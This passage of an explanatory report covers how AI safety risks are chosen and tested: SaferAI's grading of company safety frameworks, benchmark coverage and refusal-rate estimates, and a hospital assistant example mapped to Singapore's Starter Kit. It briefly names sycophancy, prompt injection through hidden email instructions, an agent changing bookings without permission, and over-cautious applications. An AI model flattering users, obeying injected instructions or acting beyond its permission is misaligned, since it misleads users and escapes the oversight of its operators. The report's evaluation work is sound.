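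Small teams can still do some tailoring. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* describes a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI. The pilot found that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and led to a recommendation to involve subject experts throughout. Those experts don't need to know much about AI, so a small clinic could start with its receptionists. Small firms can also borrow a list from their industry, such as Bloomberg's financial categories, and change the parts that don't fit.

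### When developers choose their own risks

Developers who choose which threats to assess can leave out the awkward ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the best evidence on how they explain those choices. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies on 65 criteria, using only each company's published safety framework. A criterion scored 0% if the framework didn't mention it, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

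Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies could have built much better frameworks using practices already adopted in the industry. Scores for identifying risks were especially low.

| What the graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | OpenAI scored highest, at 63%, followed by Google DeepMind at 43% |
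| Reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | Nine companies scored 0%, and none scored above 10% |
| Models of how each risk could lead to harm | Scores ranged from 4% to 41% |

The graders wanted risk models to lay out causal pathways, estimate probability and severity, incorporate red-team findings, and be checked by outsiders. Meta scored 41% because it published threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. xAI scored 31%, partly for its five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity for its scenarios.

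OpenAI and Meta list conditions a risk must meet for inclusion, such as being plausible and severe, but don't explain why the risks they exclude fail those conditions. Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on them is still immature. This is a weak reason, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that a risk is low. But since Cohere has stated its reason, outsiders can challenge it.

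The grading doesn't show that any company deliberately hid a risk. The graders saw only public documents, so a company with good private analysis could score badly. They adapted their criteria from a risk-management framework that one of them had co-written, and SaferAI graded a G42 framework that it had helped write. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%.

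A later assessment used SaferAI's indicators but had its own expert panel assign letter grades. The table compares the safety framework grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with those in the July 2026 edition.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
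| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Most of these changes are small enough that they could come from differences in judgement, since the panel gained a member and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. But the complaint about self-selection persisted in 2026, when one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised a narrow definition of dangerous capabilities that came with "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

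Common criteria made these gaps visible, which is a strong argument for using such criteria. But the people who write them have interests too. Artificial Analysis developed the taxonomy behind its index with NVIDIA, Microsoft and more than 20 other organisations, several of which build models or sell security products. The taxonomy includes sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), but the index doesn't test for it yet, which is a major omission for makers of companion chatbots.

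### Uses nobody planned for

People use products in ways their makers didn't intend. A patient waiting for a scan might ask the appointments assistant for help with a suicide note or a threatening letter to a neighbour. A risk list written only for appointment booking could miss both requests, but a general checklist would probably cover them under self-harm and violence.

However, a common checklist contains only the risks its authors thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by whether people were aware of a risk and how well they understood it.

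| Group | What the benchmarks test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks, usually with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected risks, with a search for new forms of them | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as failures on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

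The counts are approximate because the researchers coded the benchmarks by hand, but a few doubtful cases could not account for the imbalance. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable, since a standardised test needs fixed questions and nobody can write one about a risk they haven't imagined. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. This omission is easier to avoid, and the review recommends that every benchmark specify them.

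Common tests also reveal little about the size of a risk. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The review suggests adjusting a benchmark result for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The table applies this formula to the review's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

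| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The review gives different results for the last two rows, but they don't follow from its formula. With either set of results, fairly similar refusal rates can imply very different numbers of unsafe replies. The formula leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is the most serious problem. It also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts.

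The hospital could take refusal rates from a common benchmark and use its own messages to work out what share fall into each risk category. Its patients probably mention self-harm more often than ChatGPT users do, and ask for sexual content less often. It would then have an estimate for its own patients without writing every test itself.

The number of users matters too. As an illustration, the review includes a benchmark for American teenagers who discuss their mental health with AI. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates are rough, but they show how two products with the same test score can pose very different risks to the public.

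### Building a hybrid

The hospital could combine a common checklist with a tailored taxonomy in six steps:

1. Run a small fixed set of common tests.
2. Add categories for its own tools, data and patients.
3. Write down a reason for each category it leaves out.
4. Ask an outsider to review the list before testing starts.
5. Let testers look for problems that aren't on the list.
6. Match its own categories to shared ones when it reports the results.

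The hospital should run the common tests unchanged, including those that seem irrelevant, so that its results are comparable with everyone else's. It should report these results separately from those of its own tests, because in a combined score, hundreds of easy passes on hateful text could hide failures on urgent appointments. The common set has to be small enough to leave most of the budget for the hospital's own risks.

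A written reason is most useful if it also states what would reopen the decision.

| Category left out | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | The assistant can't make images | It gains an image tool |
| False messages from other agents | It doesn't communicate with any | An insurer's agent starts booking appointments |
| Messages in other languages | The service is for English speakers | Patients start writing in other languages |

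The third reason is poor, because some patients will write in other languages whatever the hospital intends. A reviewer who saw the table could object before testing began. If the hospital had left the category out, the reviewer might never have noticed the omission.

The reviewer needs an accurate description of the system, the right to add categories, and permission to publish any disagreement. Developers have been reluctant to grant this freedom. In SaferAI's grading, all 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Future of Life Institute found that payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limits the independence of outside testing. For the hospital, a nurse from another hospital and a patients' group might be more useful reviewers than a paid consultant.

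For the open-ended part, the hospital could reserve a tenth of its testing time for people who haven't seen its categories. They would use the assistant as they liked and report anything that worried them. The benchmark review also suggests using software to vary prompts automatically and inviting outsiders to submit failures. Any new kind of problem should then get its own category and a set of regular tests. OpenAI's first safety framework also included a commitment to look for new risks and add them to its categories, but the version SaferAI graded did not include one.

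### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA's voluntary kit is an example of a hybrid. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026 after a pilot with more than 30 companies and a public consultation. An organisation identifies its risks and sets thresholds, runs the tests, then decides whether the results are good enough. The kit has five shared risks, with public benchmarks for only some of them.

| Shared risk | Public benchmarks | What the organisation has to work out |
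|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Tests on Singapore's law and on general facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia, all in development at the time | Whether the application knows its own field and handles questions outside it |
| Bias in decision making | None | What counts as fair in this decision |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate for Western contexts, with tests for Singapore and Southeast Asia in development | Which content breaks its own policies |
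| Data leakage | None | Which sensitive data the application can reach |
| Adversarial prompts | Four sets of attacks, one still in development | How to adapt the attacks to the application |

Testing the application with questions outside its field partly addresses unplanned uses. For example, if a patient asks the hospital's assistant about tax, it should respond suitably and not make something up.

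The kit tests an application as a whole first, then its parts if the results are disappointing. If the hospital's assistant revealed another patient's appointment, the testers would next check components such as its output filter and instructions. The kit also checks whether an application is too cautious.

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because some applications need to be more accurate than others, such as a medical diagnosis tool compared with a chatbot for general customer enquiries. This makes sense, but two organisations can then both claim to have reached "baseline safety" with very different failure rates, so a buyer needs to know the threshold as well as the result. Without a common pass mark, the kit also does little to stop companies that want to lower their standards.

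None of the five risks directly covers an agent that changes a booking without permission. IMDA left agents for later work, so the hospital would also need Singapore's newer kit for agents.

### What a mapping loses

A mapping, or crosswalk, matches the categories in one list to those in another. The US-ASEAN Business Council reports that IMDA has completed one between its own guidance and NIST's profile for generative AI. A company working in both Singapore and the United States could use it to avoid repeating some work.

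The hospital could map its categories to the Starter Kit like this:

| Hospital's category | Closest shared risk | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient's data disclosed | Data leakage | Good |
| Hidden instructions in email | Adversarial prompts | Good |
| Hateful text | Undesirable content | Good |
| Mishandled suicidal message | Undesirable content | Partial, because failing to alert a nurse isn't content |
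| Unqualified medical advice | Hallucination if it is wrong, or undesirable content if it breaks hospital policy | Partial |
| Unrequested booking changes | None | None |

A mapping can hide a serious problem in a combined rate, as can Cisco's merged category for prompt injections and jailbreaks. If the assistant mishandles 10 of 100 suicidal messages but produces no hateful text in 900 other tests, its overall failure rate for undesirable content is only 1%.

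A shared label can cover very different behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as practical planning and role-play. Two companies could therefore report the same failure rate under that label even if one's chatbot writes violent stories and the other's helps plan attacks.

Organisations may also resolve partial matches differently. If one hospital counts unqualified medical advice as hallucination and another counts it as undesirable content, their scores for both risks will differ even if their assistants behave identically.

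The hospital should therefore publish its own categories next to the shared ones, with the number of tests and failures for each, and mark partial matches. It should list unrequested booking changes as unmatched rather than force them into the nearest category. If several organisations report the same unmatched category, that is good evidence that the common list needs a new entry.
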